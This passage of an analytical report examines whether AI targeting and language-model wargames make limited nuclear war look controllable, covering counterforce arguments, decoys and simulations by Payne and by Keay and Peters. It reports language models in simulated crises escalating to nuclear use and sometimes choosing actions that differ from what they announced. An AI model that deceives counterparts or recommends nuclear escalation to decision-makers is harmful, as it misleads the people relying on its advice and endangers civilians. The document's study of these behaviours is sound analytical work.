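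These cases support only a weak version of the claim that earlier tools inflated belief in control. Confident officials mostly ordered or adopted tools that suited them, and the tools then made their policies easier to defend and carry out. This may have sustained their confidence or spread it to others, but no one measured what any leader believed before and after seeing the results. The Indo-Pacific Command software and RAND's agents offer even less evidence about belief.

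The casualty estimates are the clearest example of an error that was later corrected. Correcting it required outsiders who could see the assumptions and a Senate committee willing to make the Pentagon change them. Even then, the revised figures came about ten months after Schlesinger's September briefing, while a president considering a limited nuclear strike might have a few days.

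## AI targeting and sensing: could they make a nuclear strike look small and safe?

When Schlesinger told senators in 1974 that a limited nuclear attack might kill relatively few people, the weapons of the time were not capable of a clean attack on hundreds of missile silos. Modern weapons are much more accurate, and AI helps armed forces find targets for them. A leader considering limited nuclear use might now be reassured by a damage estimate that predicts few deaths, which would make the strike look limited. With a detailed picture of the opponent's forces, the leader might also believe they can foresee the opponent's reply, or even prevent it.

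### What AI adds to targeting

Image-recognition software can search satellite and drone pictures for objects such as missile launchers much faster than people can. Fusion software combines the pictures with radar and intercepted signals, so that a blurred shape and a radio transmission from the same place produce a single identification with higher confidence. Tracking software links sightings over time to estimate where a vehicle or ship is now. Other programs suggest which weapon to use on each target and estimate the damage it will do.

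The best-known system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. It grew out of a 2017 project to pick out objects in drone video. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to give thousands of people at five major commands access to it (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

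The number of Maven users is a poor measure of how often the armed forces use it to choose targets. Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*, so many users may never select a target. Its nuclear role, if any, is even harder to judge. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the public does not know how any country uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command and control. The possible uses he lists include planning nuclear operations before a war and offering commanders options during one.

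### A strike that kills few people

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued for years that a nuclear strike need no longer cause mass slaughter. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (Lieber and Press, 2016), they explain that an accurate weapon can destroy a hardened target, such as a reinforced missile silo, with a much smaller explosion than a less accurate weapon would need.

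As a rule of thumb, a weapon's destructive radius grows with the cube root of its yield. The smallest setting on the American B61 bomb is about 0.3 kilotons. A 300-kiloton warhead, roughly the size that American land-based missiles carry, is 1,000 times as powerful, but its destructive radius is only about ten times as large. By this rule, a weapon that lands ten times closer to its target can destroy it with a thousandth of the yield, and it devastates about a hundredth of the area. It can also explode high in the air, which greatly reduces fallout.

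Lieber and Press developed the argument in a 2017 article, "The New Era of Counterforce". According to Ludvik (2017) in *Article Review 88*, they concluded that the likely number of civilian deaths would drop radically without fallout. Their 2009 article, "The Nukes We Need", modelled two attacks on China's silo-based intercontinental missiles, of which there were then about 20. High-yield warheads exploding at ground level would have killed three to four million people. Low-yield weapons exploding in the air would have killed fewer than 700, with a more than 95% chance of destroying all the missiles.

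The low figure assumes that the weapons explode at the right height and that the targets are few and far from cities, but China has since built more than 300 new silos. RECNA, a nuclear weapons research centre at Nagasaki University, counted deaths from radiation sickness and later cancers, and found that even a few ground-level explosions, or weapons of fairly low yield, could kill a disproportionate number of people. In one of its scenarios, a single ground-level explosion in a city caused about as many cancer deaths as a limited global nuclear war. This shows that using few or small weapons is not enough to keep deaths low, though it does not refute Lieber and Press, who modelled a very different attack.

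Accuracy does reduce deaths from the strike itself. The trouble is that those deaths may be a small part of what the leader is risking. Suppose a strike directly kills *D* people and has a probability *r* of leading to a general nuclear war that kills *W*. The expected number of deaths is

*D* + *rW*.

Let *W* be 100 million and *r* be 20%. A high-yield strike that directly kills three million people has an expected toll of 23 million. A low-yield strike that directly kills 700 has an expected toll of about 20 million. The smaller strike reduces direct deaths by more than 99.9% but the expected toll by only 13%.

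The victim might also respond more mildly because fewer of its people had died. If that cut *r* to 10%, the expected toll would fall to about 10 million. Most of the benefit would then come from the change in *r*, which a model of blast and fallout does not calculate. If the leader would otherwise have rejected the high-yield strike and kept the war conventional, the low-yield option would have raised the expected nuclear toll from near zero to about 10 million.

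Lieber and Press instead consider a leader who is losing a conventional war to the United States. They think such a leader might well use nuclear weapons first, because defeat could mean prison or death. An American president might then have to choose between a low-yield strike and letting the enemy fire again. The strike might be the least bad choice, even if it had a poor chance of ending the war. Lieber and Press also think that strong counterforce weapons might persuade such a leader to accept a "golden parachute", a safe way out, before using nuclear weapons.

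### A clear picture of the opponent's forces

A leader may also expect a strike to stay limited because the opponent will have little left to retaliate with. This requires weapons that reliably destroy their targets and sensors that find all of them.

Lieber and Press, in *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability*, estimate that in 1985 the most powerful warhead on the best American land-based missile had a 54% chance of destroying a Soviet silo. In their model, an attack on 200 silos with two such warheads each leaves 42 intact, since 0.46² × 200 is about 42. They calculate that a comparable attack in 2018 could have destroyed every silo.

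This result requires more than accuracy. Lieber and Press give the best American submarine warhead a roughly 80% chance of destroying a silo, and two independent shots at 80% would still leave about eight silos. The rest of the improvement presumably comes from better fuses and from quickly re-aiming spare missiles to replace those that fail. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a policy brief on their 2017 article, puts the figure for a submarine warhead higher, at about 90%, up from 9% in 1985. Lieber and Press caution that their model leaves out the quality of the attacker's intelligence and the chance that the victim will launch its missiles before the warheads arrive.

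Silos don't move, so AI matters more for finding mobile missiles and submarines. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press estimate that American radar satellites can now photograph the roads around North Korean missile bases at least every 90 minutes. A missile truck averaging 40 kilometres an hour could travel up to 60 kilometres between pictures. Drones could watch the roads continuously, and software could combine their video with the satellite pictures to track each truck.

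AI could also help navies track submarines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) describes how a navy might place sensors in narrow passages that submarines have to use, and mentions Task Force Ocean, an American naval research effort that tried to train software to outperform people at tracking. But Lieber and Press accept that finding hidden forces is still a major challenge. Ludvik points to their footnote admitting that the North Korean result does not directly apply to much larger countries like Russia and China.

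Even a good tracking system could make a leader much too confident about disarming an opponent. Suppose well-calibrated software locates each of 30 mobile launchers with 98% confidence, and its errors are independent. The chance that all 30 locations are right is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, but an official who hears "98%" might take it as the chance that the whole strike will succeed. The software also scores only the launchers it has detected, so a 31st launcher in an undiscovered tunnel would not lower any of the other 30 scores.

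In practice the errors would probably not be independent. A kind of camouflage that fools the software once may fool it many times. The chance of finding every launcher could then be higher than 55%, but a failure could leave ten launchers instead of one. Even one surviving launcher could be disastrous for the attacker. Von Hippel (2017), in *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"*, notes that a few warheads could gravely wound a large country.

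No one has shown that an AI system has caused the overconfidence about disarming strikes that Calabria fears. One reason to expect it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, is that people often overestimate how well a new technology works. The article adds that people can later make the opposite mistake and trust a system too little after it has improved.

### Positions and intentions

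Even a perfect map of the opponent's launchers would leave the opponent's plans uncertain, because governments often move missiles out of their bases when they fear losing them as well as when they intend to fire them.

Suppose that an opponent planning to fire would disperse its launchers 90% of the time, and one that was only afraid would do so 80% of the time. An official first thinks there is a 10% chance that the opponent plans to fire. Flawless satellite pictures then show the launchers leaving their bases. The official should raise the estimate to

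(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 11%.

The official now knows where the launchers are but almost nothing about why they moved. More pictures of the same movement would not explain the move, but intercepted orders might, since a frightened government would probably send different orders from one about to attack.

A leader considering a limited strike faces a harder problem, because the opponent has not yet decided how to respond. The opponent's leaders may not know what they would do after a nuclear explosion on their territory, and they may abandon any plan they have.

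Sensors can still help an attacker rule out some of an opponent's possible replies. A country that stores its warheads far from its missiles cannot launch a nuclear strike within minutes, and one without low-yield weapons cannot answer a small nuclear explosion with an equally small one. But if the opponent has a reasonably large arsenal, the remaining replies probably include both a ceasefire and an attack on cities.

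The attacker's information is also likely to get worse after the first nuclear explosion. As Ball argued, nuclear explosions can disrupt the sensors and radio links that control depends on. Recognition software would have learned mostly from pictures of intact vehicles and working bases, but would now have to determine whether a launcher was burnt out under the dust or had driven away an hour earlier. The leader would need that answer to decide whether to strike again or offer a ceasefire.

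### Decoys and unreliable data

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that more data and faster computers will not reliably reveal hidden nuclear forces. Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), divides this part of the argument into two.

Some of the data will be wrong, perhaps because an enemy planted it. An analyst needs a basis for deciding which reports to discount, and more reports of the same doubtful quality cannot provide one. In November 1979, for example, someone caused a false alarm by loading a training tape into an American warning computer. The tape supplied the data that a real attack would have produced, so someone had to look beyond the sensors to spot the mistake. Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI combining all the warning sensors would almost certainly have concluded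 that the attack was real.

Geist's other point comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Suppose a satellite photographs 20 identical trucks twice, an hour apart. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match the trucks in the two pictures. Algorithms can find the best match without trying them all, but with three or more pictures, no known method is always fast for the general problem. Extra pictures can therefore make the right match much harder to compute, even though they rule out some wrong ones.

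This limit applies to the worst cases. Lin points out that ordinary cases may be much easier, and that an approximate answer may be good enough if the designers understand the problem well. An army might therefore track most trucks very well on most days. But an opponent that wants to hide its missiles has a strong incentive to create the difficult cases, for example by sending identical trucks through the same tunnel.

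Geist expects the side hiding its forces to use AI too. That side knows them better than the attacker does and can test its tricks against simulated sensors. Another review titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025) describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception.

Decoys could also make it impossible to keep a disarming strike small. Suppose 20 real launchers are mixed with 80 decoys, and the attacker cannot tell them apart. An attacker that fires at ten of the 100 objects should expect to destroy only two real launchers. To be sure of destroying all 20, it would have to hit all 100, and the victim would be unlikely to see that as a limited strike.

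Hiding does not always work. According to the Belfer Center brief, the United States trailed every Soviet ballistic missile submarine at sea during parts of the Cold War. If a superpower sometimes failed to hide its submarines, a poor country with a few dozen launchers may find it very hard to hide them from the United States. Geist's argument gives good reason to doubt promises of perfect knowledge, but it does not show that every arsenal is safe.

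Decoys could also make an attacker more confident. A planner who mistakes 20 good decoys for launchers may believe that every launcher has been found, but will hesitate if he knows decoys are in use. A government that wants to deter an attack therefore has a reason to reveal that it uses decoys while keeping secret which objects are fake. If it hides the whole programme, its missiles may survive an attack that knowledge of the decoys could have prevented.

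### How a small strike looks to the victim

An attacker may consider a nuclear strike small because it would kill few people. In 2009, Lieber and Press modelled a low-yield attack that would kill fewer than 700 people but destroy all of China's silo-based intercontinental missiles. Chinese leaders would have little reason to regard such an attack as limited, because they would judge it by what they had left to defend themselves with.

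A strike on only a few targets can create the same fear. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, estimates that a disarming strike on American missiles, bombers and submarine bases would have to hit about 500 targets, but that the command system probably has only a few dozen critical points. An attacker might hit some of those points first to delay retaliation while other weapons were on their way. So even if a strike hit only three remote command posts and killed almost no one, the victim could see it as the start of an attempt to disarm it.

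Better tracking makes this problem worse. Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers and loses three. If its leaders think the attacker got lucky, they can treat the other 17 as safe and wait. If they think the attacker's software can follow every launcher, they may expect to lose the other 17 within hours. The China players in Cancian and colleagues' wargames accepted such losses because they thought they could still retaliate. Real Chinese leaders who believed the United States could track their launchers might be less calm, even if the tracking worked less well than they feared.

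Von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, criticised Lieber and Press partly for this reason. He argued that talk of disarming strikes encourages Russia to launch its missiles as soon as it detects an attack, and makes false alarms more believable. He gave an example from 1961, when the Kennedy administration told the Soviet Union that new satellites had shown the United States to be far ahead in long-range missiles. He says this drove the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to send missiles secretly to Cuba. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, so the American disclosure was probably not the only cause.

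Lieber and Press reply to such criticism that other governments already study American weapons closely and do not need academics to tell them about the danger. That is a reasonable defence of publishing their calculations, but if Russian and Chinese leaders already fear being disarmed, an American president has less reason to expect them to see a small strike as small.

### Conventional weapons as a substitute

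If AI can guide a weapon to within a few metres of a launcher, a conventional explosive may be enough to destroy it. Better targeting could then make nuclear use less likely.

Lieber and Press doubted in 2016 that conventional weapons could fully replace nuclear ones against an enemy's nuclear forces. The most powerful American conventional bomb had the explosive power of about 3 to 5 tons of TNT, compared with about 300 tons for the smallest nuclear setting. By their rule that destructive radius grows with the cube root of explosive power, the nuclear weapon would have about 4.5 times the radius and cover about 20 times the area. Jamming, bad weather or an out-of-date location could make a conventional bomb miss, but a nuclear weapon might still destroy the target. They thought this margin of error was essential for an attacker that had to destroy every weapon it aimed at.

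Better tracking reduces the need for that margin. If software can cut the uncertainty about a launcher's position from two kilometres to 20 metres, a nuclear weapon's larger blast becomes much less useful. Better sensing therefore weakens part of the military case for low-yield nuclear weapons. But deeply buried targets are harder to destroy with conventional weapons, and a conventional explosion will not satisfy a leader who wants a nuclear one as a signal.

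Ludvik thinks accurate conventional weapons can destroy even missile silos. He also found that governments that considered attacking an enemy's nuclear arsenal in past crises tended to prefer conventional weapons. The Nautilus Institute's *Potential Use of Low Yield Nuclear Weapons in a Korean Context* suggests that advanced drones and precision munitions might replace low-yield nuclear weapons in a Korean war. It adds that a country without such equipment might still consider a low-yield weapon useful on the battlefield. AI targeting may therefore reduce the American incentive to use nuclear weapons first without reducing North Korea's.

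Conventional attacks on nuclear forces are also dangerous, because a president would probably order one much more readily than a nuclear strike, and the victim would still lose launchers. Press notes that almost every major American military operation since 1991 has begun with attacks meant to deny the enemy a clear view of events and disrupt its operations, often by striking radars, communications and leaders. Such a campaign against a nuclear-armed country could make its government fear for its arsenal within days, which might give it a reason to use nuclear weapons even though the attacker had not.

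### When the opponent can still retaliate

A sensing advantage will tempt a leader less if the opponent can clearly retaliate after any attack. Saperstein, a physicist at Wayne State University, argues that no improvement in American sensors will prevent devastating retaliation from missile submarines deep in the ocean. Lieber and Press agree that the most powerful countries should be able to keep their forces secure if they spend enough. Ludvik adds that it is uncertain how vulnerable submarines are today, because secrecy forced Lieber and Press to rely largely on Cold War evidence about Soviet submarines.

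The US National Intelligence Council predicted in 2021 that nuclear war would remain "unwinnable and prohibitively costly" unless there was a major change in technology. Calabria thinks AI might be that change, though he considers the American arsenal secure for now. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's view with that of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that a rival's development of superintelligent AI, far more capable than people, could create an opportunity for a disarming strike. AI is advancing quickly enough that today's limits on tracking may not last. Still, an attacker would have to trust an untested system with the survival of its own cities.

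According to NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, optimists in this debate think that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying every enemy missile still faces a 5% chance of nuclear retaliation, which most leaders would probably find unacceptable in peacetime. Ludvik reviewed crises between small nuclear powers and much stronger enemies, and found that the stronger side considered disarming attacks but never carried one out. He attributes this restraint mainly to conventional deterrence, but also to alliances, norms and geography.

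A secure arsenal lets the victim of a small strike wait before retaliating, but the attacker cannot be sure the victim will wait. A president who no longer hopes to disarm Russia might still expect a mild response to a low-yield strike on a remote airfield, simply because the strike killed so few people.

A leader is most tempted to disarm an opponent that has a small arsenal and seems about to use it. An American president fighting North Korea might have excellent tracking, low-yield weapons and a fear that North Korea would fire first if the United States waited. Even a 55% chance of finding every launcher might then look better than doing nothing. North Korea's leaders would know this, which would give them a reason to fire before the United States found all their launchers.

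## AI wargames as evidence about nuclear escalation

Sensors can show a leader where an opponent's launchers are, but a leader considering a limited nuclear strike also needs to know how the opponent would reply. Language models will readily predict that reply. Researchers have had them play national leaders in simulated nuclear crises, sometimes hundreds of times, and counted how often the fighting stayed limited. In one 2026 experiment, the models used nuclear weapons in almost every game, while in another that year, nuclear wars often stopped well short of a general exchange. Neither team could check its results against a real nuclear war, so readers have to judge them largely by how each simulation was built.

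### How a language model plays a crisis

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text should come next, using patterns learned from a large amount of human writing. To use one in a crisis wargame, a researcher writes a prompt that describes the scenario and assigns the model a role, such as the leader of a country losing a border war. The prompt usually includes a menu of actions, from diplomatic protests to nuclear attack. The model picks one and writes an explanation. A separate program works out the consequences, adds them to the record of earlier turns that serves as the model's memory, and sends the updated text back to the model.

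A language model normally picks its next words partly at random from the likely options, so the same prompt may lead to a nuclear threat on one run and a ceasefire on the next. Researchers therefore repeat the game many times. A hundred runs can give a fairly good estimate of how often one model chooses to use nuclear weapons in response to one prompt but, as with RAND's automated leaders, they don't show how often a government would.

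Two studies from 2024 shaped this research. Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in a wargame among invented nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons, according to Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed.

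### Payne's 21 crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) went much further than these early studies. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself. Over 329 turns in total, the models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning.

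The two imaginary states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had more nuclear weapons and better technology, while Beta had a much larger army. Some scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the others could run for 40. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Each model could see what its opponent had announced and done over the last five turns, and serious deceptions stayed in the record for longer.

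The menu had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number for scoring but showed the models only the descriptions. He also added random accidents. When a model chose any nuclear option, even signalling that it might use nuclear weapons, the program sometimes replaced it with an option one to three steps higher. Only that model knew the change was accidental. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent about them, though it could have.

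Tactical nuclear use occurred in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself. General nuclear war, defined as an attack on the capital and cities, occurred three times. When one side made a move at or above the tactical threshold, the other de-escalated on the next turn only 18% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing. The most accommodating move any model made was to return its forces to where they had been before the crisis, which happened 45 times.

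Some of these figures are less reliable than they appear. Payne seems to count every action from "limited nuclear use" upwards as tactical use, but two of the higher steps are only threats to attack cities. Models made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the 95% may include one or two games in which neither side used one. An appendix lists only four retreats after 28 moves at the tactical threshold (14%), and one more would have raised the rate to 18%.

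GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. With a deadline, its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75%. Tests in open-ended crises alone would have made it seem cautious, perhaps too cautious. But a real leader might consult an adviser when a war is nearly lost and time is short, which is much closer to the games with deadlines.

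The models' forecasts are especially relevant to escalation control because Payne could check them against the opponent's next move. Claude's forecasts were the most accurate. About two-thirds were close to the actual move, and only 6% badly underestimated it. Despite this record, Claude lost one game after misreading GPT-5.2 near the end. Claude was well ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

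### The "controlled" strike

Another of GPT-5.2's games, against Gemini, shows how a model can describe a nuclear strike as controlled shortly before the strike escalates into general nuclear war. The prompt told each side that its opponent meant to overthrow its government. The game would end after 20 turns, and whoever held more territory would win. GPT-5.2 had been restrained for most of the game. On turn 18 it made a nuclear threat but ordered only conventional operations, and Gemini treated its warnings as a bluff when forecasting the next turn.

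GPT-5.2 was still behind on turn 19 and chose several low-yield strikes on troops, supply points and artillery in the disputed territory. It called the move "controlled but decisive" and "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule then raised the move by three steps, the maximum, turning it into an attack on Gemini's capital and cities. Some of the paper's footnotes describe this attack as GPT-5.2's own choice, but the main text repeatedly attributes it to the accident rule. GPT-5.2's other all-out attack also came from an accident, and only Gemini chose one deliberately.

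The word "controlled" fairly described what GPT-5.2 had ordered, but it did not account for accidents or Gemini's likely reply. An official who read it in a staff paper could easily mistake a description of the plan for a forecast of what would happen.

The game cannot show how likely such an accident would be in a real war, because Payne chose the odds. Each nuclear move had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of an accident, depending on whether the risk of miscalculation was assessed as low, medium or high. The models apparently made that assessment themselves as part of their forecasts. If so, a model that rated the risk lower was less likely to have an accident, whereas a real leader's confidence of being in control does not guarantee a lower risk.

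### What the game rewarded

Payne's rules gave the models strong reasons to escalate. The side that chose the higher escalation step gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' choices, so conceding tended to lose territory. A large enough lead ended the game. Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The victory conditions included no penalty for civilian deaths, and GPT-5.2 won the game in which it accidentally attacked Gemini's cities.

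The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In the one about regime survival, the models were reminded of the nuclear taboo but told that "all options must be considered". Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in a scenario where it had been told that survival required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent was ready, so it may simply have been following the prompt.

The models in Payne's games behaved very differently under the same rules. Claude often threatened cities but never attacked them, and GPT-5.2 tried to avoid nuclear use when it had no deadline, even though it lost games as a result. The rules therefore do not explain everything, but they make the near-universal nuclear use much less surprising. With only 21 games, the effect of the rules cannot be separated from the effects of the scenarios and the models.

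The rules may also have made general nuclear war look too rare. Of the 20 games that crossed the tactical threshold, at least 17 ended without an all-out attack, but most of those ended as soon as one side had gained enough territory, which gave the loser no chance to fire its remaining weapons. A supporter of limited nuclear options could still present the result as an 85% success rate.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that a wargame is a way to study human judgement under pressure, so a game between language models produces evidence about language models and very little about people. Ankit Panda studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie runs wargames at the University of California, Berkeley. They think the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. Nuclear strategists have written a great deal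 about threats and resolve, and much less about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war after a few explosions. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private, where models can't learn from them.

Panda and Reddie's objection is strong against using Payne's results to predict what Beijing would do. It is weaker against using them to study what advice a language model might give an American president, because the model's own tendencies then matter. They accept that such games can reveal those tendencies. Payne likewise writes that AI simulation is useful only if researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning.

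Most people will have learned of the experiment from headlines. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reported that GPT escalated to all-out nuclear war in 14% of instances, but did not mention the accident rule. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) used the same 95% for something much milder, the share of games in which both sides signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. Newer models have since replaced all three that Payne tested and may behave differently.

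### Keay's war over Taiwan

Leo Keay, a doctoral student at King's, thinks abstract games like Payne's reveal little about how a real war would escalate. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a RUSI article for the UK PONI network of nuclear specialists, he describes a different method, in which the model receives a detailed scenario, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, along with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames. The model must then explicitly weigh escalation against restraint. Keay repeats this hundreds of times under varying conditions and looks at the range of outcomes.

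Escalation in these simulations "often remains bounded". A country tends to use nuclear weapons when it is about to lose a regional war, before its survival is at stake, and its strikes are usually few and aimed at military targets. Keay says the simulations are meant to explore how a war might develop, not to predict it. This is a reasonable use, because a planner who sees an unexpected route to general war in one run out of a hundred has learned something useful, even if the true chance is far from 1%.

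*From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* (Keay and Peters, 2026) reports figures from a simulated war over Taiwan. Robert Peters works at the Heritage Foundation and has argued elsewhere that AI could help officials understand escalation. He and Keay had GPT-5.1 play both the United States and China. They ran four versions of the war 100 times each, varying factors such as the leaders' appetite for risk and the unity of America's allies.

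| Version of the war | Main reported results |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with modest regional nuclear forces on both sides | China won 32%, the United States won 21%, 24% ended in negotiation, 21% in stalemate and 2% in catastrophic escalation |
| More American nuclear weapons in the region | The United States won 35%, China won 19% and 31% ended in negotiation |
| Early American nuclear strike on Chinese invasion forces | The United States won about a quarter, and 13.7% led to a general strategic exchange |
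| Chinese nuclear strike on Guam | 37% ended in negotiation and 22% in stalemate |

The 2% in the baseline is easy to misread as the risk that nuclear use gets out of control. The United States used nuclear weapons first in about 5% of those runs and China in about 15%, so about 80 of the 100 runs involved no nuclear weapons at all. If both catastrophes happened in the other 20, the risk after nuclear use was about 10%. That is much closer to the 13.7% in the version where the United States always struck first. (The decimal is odd, since 100 runs can only give whole percentages.)

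Using one model for both sides may also have kept the wars limited. A real Chinese leader would have to guess why the United States had bombed Chinese troops. GPT-5.1 wrote both the American decision and the Chinese reaction, so it had the purpose of the strike available when it wrote the reaction. It could still include a misunderstanding in the story, but it never had to resolve a real one. Such misunderstandings helped ruin both sides in the Pentagon's Proud Prophet game.

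Human forecasters are less optimistic about sending more American weapons to the region. Experts surveyed by Open Nuclear Network (2026) and the Swift Centre put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030 at 3.4% if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region and 1.1% if it does not. In the simulations, additional American weapons reduced Chinese first use from about 15% of runs to about 10%. Both results could be right, because the simulations begin with a war, whereas the forecasts include the chance that one starts, and a crisis that makes Washington deploy the weapons would itself raise the risk.

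### A model that repeats what it has read

Before they ran any simulations, Keay and Peters argued in *Learning to Love the Bomb?* (2025) that limited nuclear war was feasible. They proposed a game with human players, whose results a language model could then rerun hundreds of times.

In October 2025, fifteen people played a Taiwan wargame from which the Heritage Foundation concluded that escalation could be contained. The American team launched the only nuclear strike of the game, on the final turn, so no one had to play out China's response. Members of the Chinese team said afterwards that they had agreed throughout to answer any American nuclear strike with some kind of nuclear retaliation. According to the foundation's own account, the war would have led to a large-scale nuclear exchange if the game had continued.

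Keay and Peters then gave GPT-5.1 data from this game, together with their theory of limited nuclear war. They wrote that they designed the simulations to "test, extend, and substantiate" that theory. Keay later wrote for RUSI that tabletop exercises had "corroborated the AI insight" about when leaders might first use nuclear weapons. If the model's data included the results of those exercises, its agreement with them is not independent support.

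Human games run by other people are a better but still imperfect check. Cancian and Heginbotham's *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan* reports that in the Taiwan wargame played 15 times, the pressure to use nuclear weapons was also greatest when China's invasion was close to defeat. But the China teams feared for Communist Party rule, which makes the stakes sound closer to existential than Keay suggests. A language model may also have learned from public accounts of games like this one.

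Some of the simulation results went against their designers' hopes. An early American nuclear strike led to fewer American victories than simply having more weapons in the region, and to many more general exchanges. Keay and Peters reported this clearly, but still advised the United States to consider using nuclear weapons first over Taiwan. They wrote that first use "may represent the only viable option" if its conventional forces were inadequate. They did use AI output to argue for limited nuclear options but, as with Schlesinger's casualty estimates, the belief that limited nuclear war can be controlled was already in place before the results were available.

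### Ten runs and one piece of evidence

An invented example shows how repeated simulations could make someone overconfident. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a limited nuclear war can be controlled. A simulation gives bounded results in 80% of runs if control is possible and in 70% of runs if it is not. The model leans towards bounded results either way, so each one is only weak evidence. After one bounded run, the official's belief should rise to

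(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 53%.

The official then sees ten runs, all bounded. If each were independent evidence, the odds that control is possible would grow by a factor of 0.8/0.7 ten times over. They would go from 1 to about 3.8, and the official's belief would rise to

3.8 / (3.8 + 1) ≈ 79%.

But the official has become far more confident mainly by treating the ten runs as independent evidence, when all of them used the same model, instructions and background reading. If these largely determine the result, the last nine runs add almost no information, and the official's estimate should still be about 53%. If the ten runs contain as much information as two independent ones, the estimate should be about 57%.

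Keay imagines AI analysts examining millions of scenarios. This would help planners find unusual sequences of events, and it would measure very precisely how the model tends to behave. But if the model would produce nuclear wars that stay limited equally often whether or not real ones can be controlled, an official who thought there was a 50% chance that they can be controlled should still think so after a million runs.

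Varying the risk appetite of imaginary leaders, as Keay and Peters did, helps only a little, because the same model still determines what a cautious or reckless leader would do. Comparing different models and different scenario writers would help more, though most language models have learned from much of the same writing on nuclear strategy.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In August 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which compared eight American and Chinese models. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and whether to build them. The team varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and gave every version to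 each model five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

Each escalation question was a single multiple-choice decision. The model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. The choices appeared in random order. No opponent replied, and the model's choice had no consequences on a later turn.

The share of answers that recommended a nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different forces and doctrines, and a nuclear threat might make more sense for one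 than for another.

The models often changed their advice when asked the same question again. They gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a president's staff asked only once, they would not know whether another run would have produced different advice. If they asked five times and got three different recommendations, they might reasonably trust the model less.

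Consistent answers are not necessarily restrained or well judged. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of answers.

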